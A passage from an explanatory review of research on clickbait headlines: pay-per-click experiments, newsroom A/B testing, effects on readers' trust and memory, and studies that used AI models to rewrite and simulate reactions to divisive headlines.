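A changing mix of outlets can create a trend even if no outlet changes its headlines. In the 20-country collection, full-sentence headlines became more common until 2018 and then less common. When Nickl and colleagues kept only the outlets sampled every year, the fall disappeared. Rozado and colleagues had a similar problem because The Huffington Post and Breitbart didn't exist in 2000. They repeated their analysis with the 18 outlets that had headlines for every year and got similar results, although the decline at right-leaning outlets was milder. A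 changing mix is the easiest of these explanations to reject because researchers can repeat an analysis with a fixed set of outlets.

Both studies also omit the wording that many readers saw on social media. *How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) compared the headlines and tweets of eight news organisations. Those that began in print or broadcasting used less clickbait in headlines than online-only outlets did, but they turned about a quarter of their plain headlines into clickbait tweets. An archive of headlines may therefore understate how much clickbait these publishers used.

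Comparing newsrooms that test headlines with newsrooms that don't may understate the effect of testing, because editors can copy a successful style without testing anything themselves. In Hagar and colleagues' records from Chartbeat, half of the websites contributed 19 tests or fewer over five years, while a couple contributed tens of thousands. If websites that tested little copied those that tested a lot, testing could have changed headlines everywhere, and the comparison would show little difference.

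### Paying writers by the click

The best causal evidence comes from a Kenyan news site that paid freelance writers 100 shillings, about a dollar, for each article. Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Engagement*, randomly assigned 72 of its writers to stay on this contract and 74 to be paid by the click, for five months from September 2017. Under the pay-per-click contract, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing, one with 800 earned 100 shillings, and one with 5,000 earned about 150.

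| Outcome | Paid per article | Effect of paying per click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 |
| Views per article in its first week | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Share of articles about politics | 35% | +33 points |
| Share of articles about national news | 38% | +19 points |
| Positive words per headline | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Negative words per headline | 0.66 | −0.01 (not significant) |
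| Editors' quality rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.69 | −0.04 (not significant) |

The change more than doubled each writer's daily views and roughly halved their pay, so the site made more money. Headlines changed much less. Writers used about one fewer positive word in every 19 headlines, and no more negative words than before. The articles themselves became noticeably more negative, but editors who didn't know how each writer was paid rated their quality about the same.

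The effect on subject matter was large, but calling it "more politics" is misleading. Writers paid by the click published only about 0.16 articles a day. If 68% of those were political, they published about 0.11 political articles a day, compared with about 0.22 for the other group. This calculation is rough because the shares are averages across the days on which writers published, but it suggests that writers mainly stopped producing articles about other subjects. Readers who relied on the site for local news probably lost more from this than from any change in headline style.

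The experiment took place around a disputed presidential election, when political stories drew unusually large audiences. The control group also wrote less about politics after the change, perhaps because the writers paid by clicks had already covered the same stories and editors often rejected duplicates. This decline would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

Writers in both groups could see how many views their articles got, so the experiment shows the effect of tying pay to clicks rather than the effect of starting to measure them. Few publishers go as far as this site did. Digiday's *Publishers sour on traffic-based bonuses* reports that Gawker, an American blog network and early user of such bonuses, later disavowed them.

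### Who chooses the headline

In most newsrooms that test headlines, people still decide which ones to test and usually which one to publish. *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (Hagar and Diakopoulos, 2019) reports on interviews held in 2018 with nine people at American publishers and one at a company that sold testing software. Reporters and editors typically wrote two to five versions of a headline. A specialist in audience growth, whom the researchers call an "optimizer", ran the test and explained the result.

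Two of the newsrooms automatically published the headline that won the test. In others, editors could overrule the result, and they had the final say on whether a headline was accurate and conveyed the point of the story. Taste could also be a reason to overrule it. One interviewee's newsroom sometimes used an explicit headline on social media and kept a vaguer, more magazine-like one on the article page, regardless of the test result.

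Eight of the ten disliked clickbait and described it as a fashion that publishers had abandoned after readers objected. Only one discussed how testing might encourage it. Some reporters had told this person that they deliberately wrote "very clickbaity headlines" to win tests, because the site showed their stories more often when they won. An editor who checks only for accuracy wouldn't stop this, since a teaser can be accurate.

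Interviewees also treated every version they tested as a fair account of the story, and gave little thought to which angle would get more clicks. A test of the two earlier factory-closure headlines would decide whether readers hear about the losses or the jobs, though it might seem to decide only the wording.

Test results also influenced headlines that nobody tested. Optimizers shared the results in newsletters and meetings, and used them to train junior writers. One said that test data could settle arguments with editors because both sides accepted it as an "objective third party". Once a newsroom had learned what tended to win, it often tested less. Some smaller sites stopped testing because they had too few readers for clear results.

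Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Most of the interviewees also ran the tests or wanted their newsroom to adopt them, so they had little reason to dwell on the drawbacks. Still, their accounts explain how a habit could spread from test results to headlines across a site.

### Whether metrics change what gets covered

The effect of metrics depends heavily on the newsroom. In *The Traffic Factories*, Petre (2015) studied Gawker and The New York Times, which both used Chartbeat's software. Gawker displayed its most-read stories on a constantly updated screen, publicly ranked writers by traffic and paid bonuses based on each site's audience. The Times limited reporters' access to the figures, and its editors used them mainly to support decisions they had already made.

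At Gawker, traffic could determine a story's subject as well as its headline. Nieman Lab reported that one editor assigned writers days when their job was just to attract readers. Suggested topics included dancing cat videos and fights in Burger King bathrooms.

The sociologist Angèle Christin spent several years following web journalists in New York and Paris. According to The Society Pages, editors in the American newsroom she studied relied heavily on metrics and set traffic goals, while staff writers paid less attention to metrics. In the French newsroom, editors were wary of metrics, but writers watched their numbers closely, and some said the numbers affected their moods or their reporting. Metrics may therefore influence the news even when a policy keeps them out of editors' decisions.

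Experiments and website records suggest that audience metrics have a limited effect on which stories editors feature. In *Beaten by Chartbeat*, Lamot and Van Aelst asked 136 political journalists in Belgium to rank five headlines for an invented homepage, with audience figures attached. The figures influenced the rankings, but the journalists still put hard news above soft news. According to One Man and His Blog's *How analytics impact journalists' sense of newsworthiness* (2019), journalists relied on metrics mostly when a story's importance wasn't "self-evident and undisputed".

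Zamith analysed news homepages and found that a story's popularity had little effect on whether editors promoted it, but a larger effect on whether they removed it. *Up or out* (2026) describes research by Haim that found a link between popularity and how long stories stayed on American homepages, but no comparable link in Germany.

A story that loses its place on the homepage doesn't necessarily lose most of its readers. Trilling, Dubèl and colleagues (2024) examined 12 million article views at five Dutch regional newspapers and found that promoting an article brought it more readers, but only briefly. Promotion therefore didn't make popular stories more and more popular.

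These studies mostly concern finished articles, so they would miss a local investigation that nobody wrote because an editor expected it to get few clicks. The Kenyan experiment did capture such decisions and found a much larger effect, though it used a much stronger incentive.

### What subscriptions change

When a publisher sells subscriptions, a headline that gets fewer clicks can earn more if it pleases more readers. In the earlier Ebola example, the plain headline got 100 clicks and pleased 80 readers, while the teaser got 200 clicks and pleased 40. If the publisher earns only one cent in advertising per click, the plain headline earns $1 and the teaser $2. If each pleased reader is also worth five cents in expected subscription income, the plain headline earns $5 and the teaser $4.

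The publisher has to measure more than clicks to notice this, because the teaser would still win an ordinary headline test. The Reuters Institute's *Editorial Analytics* describes publishers that now measure reading time and loyalty as well as page views, and The Guardian lists "deeply read" articles beside its most-viewed ones.

A paywall can also give publishers a reason to leave the main fact out of a headline, since readers who learn it there may not need to subscribe. Subscription publishers still need clicks to find new subscribers.

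The New York Times has sold online subscriptions since 2011, yet over the two decades its headlines followed the same trends as other outlets'. This doesn't show that subscriptions had no effect, since its headlines might have changed more without them. Nickl and colleagues didn't compare subscription newspapers with free ones, or the Times' headlines before and after the paywall. Publishers may also find it harder to rely on subscribers. Oniang'o, in *Micropayments for news have failed everywhere. Can they succeed in Kenya?*, reports that income from readers is under strain worldwide and that audiences feel overwhelmed by paywalls. Publishers that can't find enough subscribers will have more reason to chase clicks.

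## What clickbait does to readers

News headlines have drifted towards Upworthy's style, but this harms readers only if it changes what they believe, learn or trust. Researchers have tested this by changing a story's headline or style and questioning people afterwards. Clickbait makes a post less believable, but the main experiment on its wider effects found no change in trust in the media or in hostility between parties. There is stronger evidence that misleading headlines do harm.

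### Less believable posts

In an experiment published as *The clickbait paradox* in November 2026, Vijaykumar showed 203 adults mock social media posts that were either true or false and written in either a clickbait or a plain style. Each person saw all four kinds and rated how truthful and credible each post seemed, and how likely they would be to like, comment on or share it.

People rated clickbait posts as less truthful and less credible than plain ones, and the drop was larger for true posts. In an invented example on a scale from 1 to 7, a plain true post scores 5 and a plain false one scores 3. Clickbait styling might lower these scores to 4 and 2.5. The true post loses twice as much as the false one, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, which makes it harder for readers to tell truth from falsehood.

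Vijaykumar suggests that stylistic cues especially undermine trustworthy information. A simpler explanation is that people already doubted the false posts, so their ratings had less room to fall. In the invented example, the true post loses 20% of its rating and the false one 17%, a small difference. Either way, a publisher with an accurate story has more credibility to lose. Cooperativa's *Investigación concluyó que el "clickbait" ahuyenta las visitas y socava la confianza* (2026) reports that the researchers advise serious news outlets to avoid exaggerated styles on social media.

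In *Are we willing to share what we believe is true?*, people rated soberly written news as truer than news in a populist style, but whether an item was true affected their ratings more. In Vijaykumar's study, participants who knew less about how news media work were more likely to find clickbait credible.

### Why sites still profit from it

Participants in the experiment said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share any of the posts, and even less likely if the post was clickbait. The experiment didn't measure visits or clicks, so it can't show that clickbait drives visits away, as the Spanish headline of Cooperativa's report claims. A teaser can get a click from someone who would never share it, and the site earns its money from clicks.

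People also predict their own behavior poorly, as the headline tests showed. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter X* measured real reactions to 25,600 tweets from four American news outlets. Tweets with more sensational features received more likes, the opposite of what Vijaykumar's participants predicted for themselves. But the tweets covered different stories, so dramatic events may have attracted both the sensational wording and the likes.

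Even if people report their reactions accurately, an average rating can hide the few people whose clicks matter to a publisher. Suppose 1,000 people see a plain headline and 10 click. A teaser shown to the same number annoys 700, leaves 285 indifferent and gets 15 clicks. The teaser has a worse average rating but brings in 50% more traffic. The engagement results are consistent with this. The drop for clickbait occurred mainly among people with more media knowledge, so a site could lose their approval and still earn money from everyone else.

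Clickbait may reduce traffic later, when annoyed readers stop coming back. Editors at The Washington Post told the political scientist Matthew Hindman that headlines chosen for maximum clicks had lowered the site's traffic, because they put off the readers most likely to open a second or third article. This is only an anecdote without published figures, but an ordinary headline test would miss such a loss.

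### An experiment that found no wider harm

In *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020) tested whether clickbait makes readers lose trust in the news generally, rather than just doubt a single post. They ran the same experiment on 1,608 people from Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, and 1,303 people who had clicked an eye-catching advertisement on Facebook.

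Most participants read the same CNN Money article about American employment figures, under one of four headlines. One was "Trump economic policies working", and its clickbait version was "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" The other two headlines said the policies were not working, and the clickbait version taunted Republicans instead of Democrats. A fifth group read a sports story. Everyone then rated their feelings towards each party from 0 to 100 degrees, answered questions about trust in the media, and took a short quiz on facts from the employment article.

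The researchers expected clickbait to increase polarisation and reduce trust. They also expected it to help people remember the article, because excitement can sharpen attention. None of these effects appeared in either sample. The closest result was a small fall in trust in online media among Mechanical Turk participants (p = 0.09, before correcting for multiple outcomes).

People had generally paid attention, since those who read the employment article usually did better on the quiz than those who read about sport. Among independents on Mechanical Turk, reading that Trump's policies were working lowered warmth towards Republicans by 7.8 degrees with the plain headline and 7.7 with the clickbait one, compared with reading about sport. The clickbait headline's taunt at Democrats therefore seems to have had no additional effect.

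Those estimates are similar, but each could be off by about 7 degrees, judging by the standard errors in the study's 2019 manuscript. A comparison across all the Mechanical Turk participants would be more precise, but with roughly 320 people per headline, it could still easily miss an effect of 2 or 3 degrees. That is about how much Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings by rearranging their feeds for a week.

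The experiment also tested only one kind of clickbait, headlines such as "Democrats won't like this economic news" that provoke readers but don't withhold information. It can't isolate the effect of deception either, because the same neutral article appeared under headlines with opposite conclusions, and it supported the plain headlines no better than the clickbait ones.

The people most likely to fall for clickbait may not have taken part. Munger has called the Mechanical Turk sample "essentially useless" for this question, because it contained nobody below a certain level of digital skill. The Facebook sample included such people, but many found the survey too hard. When participants had to click a headline and read the story in a separate tab, 31% of the Facebook group dropped out, compared with 6% on Mechanical Turk. The null result is therefore most informative about people who are comfortable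 online.

Participants also couldn't choose what to read, so this part of the survey couldn't test what the researchers consider the most important way clickbait could affect politics, by changing which stories people read. A teaser may lead someone to read about a celebrity instead of the budget, or to read political news they would otherwise skip. In a separate part of the survey, people saw sets of four headlines and picked the story they would most like to read from each. Clickbait made up 47% of the political stories they chose. Older people chose clickbait a little more often and Democrats a little less. But the headlines had no pictures or publisher's name, and nobody had to read the stories they picked.

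Two other experiments did find that clickbait can give people a false belief. Hillygus, in *Misusing Polls in the Media*, studied "survey clickbait", which uses dubious questions or misleading interpretations to make the public look shockingly ignorant. People who saw it overestimated how ignorant Americans are. This doesn't contradict Munger and colleagues, because their clickbait headlines made the story more provocative but added no new facts.

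### One headline and years of headlines

Testing people after they read a headline once can show whether it changes their answers a few minutes later. It reveals very little about the effect of reading such headlines every day for ten years, because small effects may add up or fade.

Suppose each clickbait headline lowers a reader's trust by 0.01 degrees on a 100-degree scale. No experiment of this size could detect a loss that small. If the losses never faded, 1,000 headlines would lower trust by 10 degrees. But if the reader saw ten a day and recovered half of the accumulated loss each night, the total loss would never exceed 0.2 degrees. The single-exposure experiment would give the same null result in both cases.

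The comparison groups have also been seeing clickbait for years. An experiment with adults can measure the effect of one more headline, but it can't compare those adults with people who have never seen clickbait. If clickbait had already done most of its damage, one more headline would change little.

Repeated exposure could even make people trust particular claims more. In *You won't believe it!*, people judged clickbait headlines to be truer if they had seen them before, although the increase was smaller than for ordinary statements. Someone who sees the same dubious health claim every week might doubt it at first but gradually come to accept it.

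Studies that follow people over time are more realistic but less specific. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, combined records of people's online activity with two large surveys that questioned the same Americans repeatedly, one covering the 2020 election and the other the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not significantly associated with a decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is some evidence against large cumulative harm, but Garrett measured social media use as a whole, and two people who spend the same time on Facebook may see very different amounts of clickbait.

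The long decline in trust can't settle the question either. American trust in the news media has been falling since the 1970s, long before web headlines existed, so clickbait can't have started the decline, though it may have added to it.

People blame clickbait when researchers ask what they distrust. In an Australian study described in AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026), 55 adults collected 1,564 pieces of online content and judged 322 of them, about a fifth, to be false, misleading or untrustworthy. The sources they named most often included mainstream outlets with clickbait-style headlines. The researchers asked participants to look for untrustworthy content and had no comparison group, so the AdNews headline overstates the evidence. The findings do suggest that many readers notice the problem at ordinary news outlets as well as on obscure websites.

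A better test would run for months and change the headlines people see. Researchers have used browser extensions to rearrange social media feeds, and a similar extension could replace teasers with plain headlines for a random half of its users. It could also record what users read and what they trust.

### Whether the article corrects the headline

Misleading headlines can affect readers' memory and reasoning even when they read the whole article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) found this in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, using headlines that weren't plainly false but emphasised a secondary point over the main one. After reading, participants answered questions about what the article contained and what followed from it.

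In a second experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 47 students read invented crime reports with a photograph of someone involved, such as a victim, a culprit or a prosecutor. The headline and first paragraph were sometimes about a different person. Students generally felt more positive about the victims and prosecutors than about the culprits, but the headline still influenced how they felt about the person pictured. The sample is small, and a student reading an invented story has little reason to check a first impression. Still, the correct information in the reports didn't fully undo the headline's effect.

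False information may be harder to correct when a news report only implies it. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* compared the two kinds and found that implied misinformation was more resistant to correction, even when the correction came with another explanation of what had happened. The difference wasn't simply due to people being less willing to believe the correction.

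This matters for faithfulness checks, which work best on stated claims. The earlier coffee headline left out the mice, and that omission is harder for software to detect than the false claim in Google's headline about the drone ban. If the finding about news reports also applies to headlines, the omission could also leave readers with a more stubborn false belief than the false claim would.

Many people see a headline but never open the article. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) cites an estimate that nobody clicked on 59% of the links people shared on Twitter, and a study of more than 35 million Facebook posts in which people forwarded about 75% of news links without clicking on them. Some of those people may have read the story elsewhere. But for those who hadn't, and for friends who scrolled past the link, the article couldn't correct a false impression left by the headline.

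Accuracy also seems to affect sharing less than it affects other reactions. Vijaykumar's participants said they were less likely to like or comment on false posts than true ones, but about as willing to share them.

### Rewriting headlines to be less divisive

Even if anger and conflict attract readers, research from the University of Bergen suggests that calmer headlines may lose few of them. *Disse nyhetene klikker vi lettest på* (Norwegian for "These are the news stories we click on most easily"; Trattner, 2026) describes a study presented at RecSys, a conference on recommendation systems. The researchers first analysed headlines from more than 20,000 articles in the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. Negativity and conflict were more common in headlines about politics, society and war than in those about lifestyle and entertainment. They then used AI to rewrite headlines, and people found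 the new versions less polarising but no less interesting.

The finding is compatible with a real loss of clicks. Robertson and colleagues' results imply that removing two negative words from an Upworthy headline would reduce clicks by about six per 10,000 impressions, or 4.5%. Readers' ratings of their own interest would be unlikely to show so small a difference. At that rate, a publisher with a million clicks a day would lose 45,000, though some editors might accept that loss for less divisive headlines.

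Changing a few words may not make a headline seem less divisive. Feroz and Kunst showed 176 American Republicans ten opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC, each with its one-sentence description. Each item appeared at random either in its original form or in a version where OpenAI's o3-mini had replaced emotional words with milder ones. For example, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate".

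The researchers also used o3-mini to simulate 176 Republicans with the same ages, attitudes and other characteristics as the real ones. The table gives the effect of the rewrites in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating of the headline | Effect on real Republicans (95% confidence interval) | Effect on simulated Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | +0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | +0.27 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | +0.25 |
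| Open to considering its perspective | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.16) | +0.29 |
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.04) | −0.44 |

The rewrites had no detectable effect on people. All four simulated effects lie outside the range compatible with the human results, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference. Five other OpenAI models also wrongly predicted effects. A newsroom that relied on any of these models would have adopted rewrites that had no detectable effect on people.

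When 100 other conservatives saw both versions side by side, they did rate the milder ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 on a 100-point scale compared with 63.1. People can notice a difference when comparing two versions even if it has no effect on them when they see only one, as they would in a feed. The same problem could affect the Yale experiment, because its evaluators chose between headlines.

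Feroz and Kunst then let o3-mini restructure the sentences and told it to use a conservative style of communication. In one example from its instructions, "None of us are safe from a lawless White House" became "Concerns grow over unlawful actions by the current White House". This time conservatives found the rewritten headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to consider the views in them. Liberals didn't react against the changes.

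That is encouraging, but the rewrite also changes the meaning, turning a columnist's own accusation into what reads like a news report about unnamed people's concerns. A conservative who opened the column expecting that tone would still find the accusation. Even the simple word changes had this problem, since raters thought 24% of the rewritten versions they judged had changed a factual claim. A newsroom would have to check both that a rewritten headline is calmer and that it is still faithful to the original.

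The models predicted the results of the deeper rewrites better and usually got the direction right. But they overestimated some of the effects, and three of the six wrongly predicted that liberals would dislike the new versions. All six also wrongly predicted that the rewrites would work better on people who identified strongly with their political side.

GPT-4o mini overestimated the effect of milder words on Republicans but predicted less than half of the real effect of phrasing an Upworthy headline as a question, so a fixed discount wouldn't correct its predictions. A newsroom that wants calmer headlines without losing readers would have to test them on people, recording both clicks and trust. Feroz and Kunst asked whether readers were receptive to a columnist's view but didn't ask whether they would click on the column.
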